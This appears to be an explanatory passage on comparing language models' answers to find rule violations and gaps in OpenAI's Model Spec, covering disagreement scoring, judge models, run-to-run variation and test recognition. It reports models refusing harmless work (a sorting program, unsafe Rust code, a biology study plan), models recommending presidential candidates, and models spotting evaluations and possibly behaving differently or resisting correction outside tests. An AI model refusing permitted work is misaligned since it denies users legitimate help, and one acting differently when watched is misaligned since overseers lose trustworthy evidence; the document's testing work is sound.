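The answers were free text, so the researchers needed a common scale. For each request and each of its two values, Claude 4 Opus described seven ways of answering, from one that strongly opposed the value (0) to one that strongly favoured it (6). An automated step then matched every answer to the closest description. Asking a model directly for a number would have been simpler, but Zhang and colleagues note that this often gives inconsistent results. They calculated

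disagreement = the larger of SD(scores for value 1) and SD(scores for value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If five models score 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 for one value, the SD is 1.96. If they score 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2 for the other, it is 0.8, so the request's disagreement is 1.96. The researchers counted anything from 1.5 upwards as high.

This measure detects even splits better than lone dissenters. If eleven models score 5 and the twelfth scores 0, the standard deviation is only 1.38, so the request falls below the threshold. When Villa and colleagues compared security libraries, they valued cases with a single dissenter most.

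Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for outliers separately. They counted an answer as an outlier if its score differed by at least 4 points from the scores of at least nine other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers, for different reasons. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose, Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris and GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden, although the researchers expected a model to stay neutral. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other older Claude models were outliers because they were too strict. When a student asked for a short program to sort numbers, they declined to write it and offered a lesson instead.

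Of 300,000 sufficiently distinct requests, more than 220,000 produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 caused disagreement among most of them. These shares don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict.

### What the disagreements predicted

To test whether disagreement pointed to rules being broken or faulty, Zhang and colleagues examined the five OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini). OpenAI's detailed set of rules was the only one public at the time. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each read the whole Model Spec of April 2025 and marked answers as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer was flagged if at least two judges marked it non-compliant or ambiguous.

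The table covers 1,000 requests of each kind. Its middle column follows from the published figures by subtraction.

| Requests | All five answers passed | Some passed, some flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

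Disagreement among the OpenAI models was a good sign that at least one had broken the rules. The judges flagged at least one answer on 82% of requests where the models disagreed, compared with 24% of random requests. In most of these cases another model's answer passed, so the rules could be followed and the flagged model was probably at fault.

Zhang and colleagues were more interested in requests where the judges flagged all five answers. If very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. The judges flagged all five answers 4.6 times as often when the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as they did in the random sample. The share of such requests rose from 0.7% where the models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most, so even strong disagreement usually did not lead to such a case. Nobody had a separate list of all the gaps in the rules, so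 the study can't show what share of them this method finds.

### A fault in the model or a gap in the rules

In one case, the models disagreed over a request for code that used "unsafe" Rust, a standard feature of the programming language whose name has nothing to do with hacking. The larger models refused while the smaller ones wrote the code, so the refusals were mistakes that better training could correct. A tester therefore can't settle a disagreement by trusting the more capable model.

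Training can't fix a contradiction in the rules. Some requests were for information that might serve honest research or cause harm. Models broke the Model Spec's safety rules if they provided it and its rule to assume the user's best intentions if they refused. Another request was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and another the market. The judges faulted both for not being objective, but the rules did not make clear what an objective answer to a moral question would be.

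In such cases people have to decide what they want, just as the IETF working group had to consider the unclear wording about empty names in certificates. Counting the models on each side shows how they behave now, but it doesn't settle how they should behave.

Models can also differ in ways the rules permit. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges passed every answer. OpenAI could keep allowing both kinds of refusal or add a rule requiring the more helpful kind.

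These classifications depend on the judge models, which often disagreed. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed 67.5% of the time, while random flagging at the same rates would produce about 51% agreement. When the researchers counted an answer as flagged if any judge flagged it, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models failed rose from 9.7% to 49.4%. The number of apparent gaps therefore depends heavily on how many judges must flag an answer.

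Zhang and colleagues checked examples by hand and concluded that most of these disputes came from different readings of the rules rather than oversights. In one, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one that contained no false statements. o3 rated it compliant, but Claude 4 Sonnet found that omitting well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual. OpenAI could clarify whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

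### Models trained on one set of rules

OpenAI's five models resemble independent protocol implementations more closely than models from five different companies do, because they share a specification. Differences between companies' models can reflect deliberate choices as well as mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' data, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. These patterns could come from the companies' rules, but also from their training data.

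But models from one company share much more than a specification. The same staff decide what the rules mean and how to teach them, so one misreading can affect every model. Their training data probably also overlaps more than that of models from different companies. In this respect they are more like successive versions of Geth than like Geth and OpenEthereum.

The models may not share exactly the same specification. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, almost a year before the version of the Model Spec that the judges applied, so some of its violations may reflect changes in the rules.

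Such a comparison would have missed one of the study's examples because the models behaved alike. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation because, under the Model Spec, models were supposed to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The Model Spec also included a similar example in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. Someone who put more weight on the Model Spec's requirement for factual accuracy might defend the refusals.

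Two companies that separately trained models on the same text would be a better match for independent protocol implementations. *Anthropic unveils new constitution for Claude emphasizing understanding over rule following* reports that Anthropic released Claude's constitution under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use it, so companies could legally do this with that text. The two models would probably still have learned from many of the same websites and books, but a misreading by one company's staff would no longer affect both.

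Models from the same company can also differ because of the software around them. Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it. The refusal came from a separate filter that Anthropic had added to guard against biological weapons. Changing the constitution would not have prevented the refusal, and a tester who compared only the final answers could easily have blamed the wrong component.

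### Variation from run to run

A certificate library normally returns the same result each time it checks a given certificate, but a language model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. One answer from each model therefore can't show whether two models differ or whether each is inconsistent.

Suppose Model A refuses a certain request with probability *p* and Model B with probability *q*. In a single run of each, they differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs of A differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of B with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Here are two invented cases:

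| A refuses | B refuses | A and B differ | Two runs of one model differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 18% |

In the first case, the models disagree half the time even though they behave identically. In the second, most of the disagreement reflects a real difference. Subtracting the average variation within the models from the variation between them leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is 0 in the first case and 0.64 in the second.

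The tester has to estimate *p* and *q* from many repeated runs. If two models both refuse half the time and each is run ten times, their refusal counts will differ by three or more in about 26% of tests.

Zhang and colleagues scored one answer per model, so their figures combine differences between models with random variation in each model's answers. They also selected the requests with the highest disagreement from hundreds of thousands, which favours requests where chance increased the disagreement. Repeating the selected requests would show how many of the disagreements persist.

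Inconsistency within a single model is also worth recording. A model that refuses the same request half the time has not learned a settled response, perhaps because the rules do not provide one. A tester would usually treat such behaviour in a protocol library as noise or a bug, but in a model it may point to the same gap in the rules as a disagreement between models.

### Models that recognise a test

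A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not prove that the model changed its behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

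This complicates comparisons because several models may recognise the same test. If they all accept a shutdown order in an obviously artificial exercise, their agreement is little evidence of what they would do during a real task. If one model recognises the test and another does not, the results can also show a false difference between them. Requests like those in Zhang and colleagues' study may be especially easy to recognise as tests, since language models wrote them to force a conflict and many make extreme demands.

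Google's engineers often test new software on samples of real production data, and an AI developer could compare models on real requests, with users' permission. Outside testers rarely have such data, but they can give each model the same request in two settings, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like ordinary work, and repeat both enough times to account for random variation. If a model accepts correction in the first setting and resists it in the second, the tester has found a discrepancy within one model.
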